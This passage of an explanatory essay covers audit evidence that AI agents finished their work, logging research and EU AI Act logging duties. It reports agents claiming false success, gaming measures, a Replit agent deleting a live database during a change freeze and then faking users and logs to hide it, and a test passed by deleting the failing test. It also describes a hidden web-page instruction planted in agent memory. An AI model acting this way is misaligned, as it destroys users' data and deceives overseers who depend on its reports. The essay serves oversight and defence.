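Few agent systems have a theorem of this kind. In August 2026, Ng and colleagues published an audit of the public documentation of 12 systems, including Claude Code, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot's coding agent. Eleven are products or tools, and one, OSWorld, is a benchmark. The table shows how many of the 12 fully met each criterion.

| What the system provides | Systems out of 12 |
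|---|---|
| Outputs of the tools the agent used | 11 |
| Changes to files | 9 |
| A structured log | 7 |
| Test runs | 5 |
| Screenshots | 4 |
| A check on evidence before the work counts as finished | 2 |

The two systems with a check at the end are GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which relies largely on tests the customer's own developers set up, and OSWorld. Four others have a partial check. Most systems therefore collect material that could confirm or refute an agent's claim to have finished, but leave the user to compare the two. The audit covers only what the makers document, so some systems may do more. It also has no column for tamper-evidence, so it doesn't show how many of the logs someone could edit unnoticed.

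Ng and colleagues also collected 31 cases in which a model or agent claimed success and was wrong, plus one disputed case. In 13 of the 32, the system had made something up. In eight the result didn't work, in five it had harmful side effects, in four it was incomplete, and in two the system had gamed the measure of success. In one case, a lawyer submitted a brief with six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In another, an agent on the programming service Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. An agent that can write to the log can falsify it, so the harness (the software around the model) has to write the entries.

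For each case, Ng and colleagues identify the minimum evidence that would have exposed the false claim. Looking up citations would have been enough in eight cases, captured logs in another eight, and running tests in seven. The rest needed a person's approval, a check on some outside system or a screenshot. We can't estimate from these cases how often agents make false claims, because the researchers selected incidents that had become public. A check at the end also comes too late to prevent an agent from deleting a database, so that case needs a gate before the deletion.

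The checks can also be wrong. Ng and colleagues suggest accepting a program repair if the agent has saved a non-empty change and the tests pass. An agent could meet these conditions by deleting the failing test, unless the harness compares the tests with the developers' own copy. A change can also repair the fault, pass every test and still send passwords to a stranger, although Ng and colleagues claim that an agent couldn't produce a valid test run for a change that steals data.

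Even a complete list of tool calls may not show how a failure began. Shah and Kathrotia describe an agent that reads a web page with a hidden instruction and saves part of the page to its memory. In a later session, it retrieves that note and does something forbidden. A log of tool calls contains the forbidden action but not its link to the web page. Agents also summarize their own history when it gets too long. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of the restrictions users had set.

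Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each movement of information into or out of the agent's working text, memory and surroundings. They tested the idea on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a planted fault. The full records led to the exact step where the fault began in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. They planted the kinds of fault that their records were designed to reveal, so real failures will probably be harder to trace. The overhead was small, at about 524 bytes per record and typically less than a tenth of a millisecond of computing time.

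### Who reads the log

A million agent runs a day, each producing a thousand records of about half a kilobyte, would generate half a terabyte of logs daily. Nobody can read that much, so software has to select what people see, and people may stop responding to its warnings, as the controllers at Fort Totten did. Missing information makes this worse by causing false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers ran existing agent logs through a monitor with general safety rules. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs rarely showed whether a person had approved an action and never showed when it happened.

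The person reading a log also needs some independence from the organisation that keeps it. Google could act on the false certificate because the log was public and browser makers could stop trusting the certificate authority, but subpostmasters had no comparable power over the Post Office.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems the act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

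Articles 19 and 26 require providers of high-risk systems and organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Providers must give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

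Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, copies held by outsiders or enough detail to replay a decision. A provider could comply with an ordinary database that its own staff can edit. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, since many of the subpostmasters needed records from years earlier to challenge their convictions.
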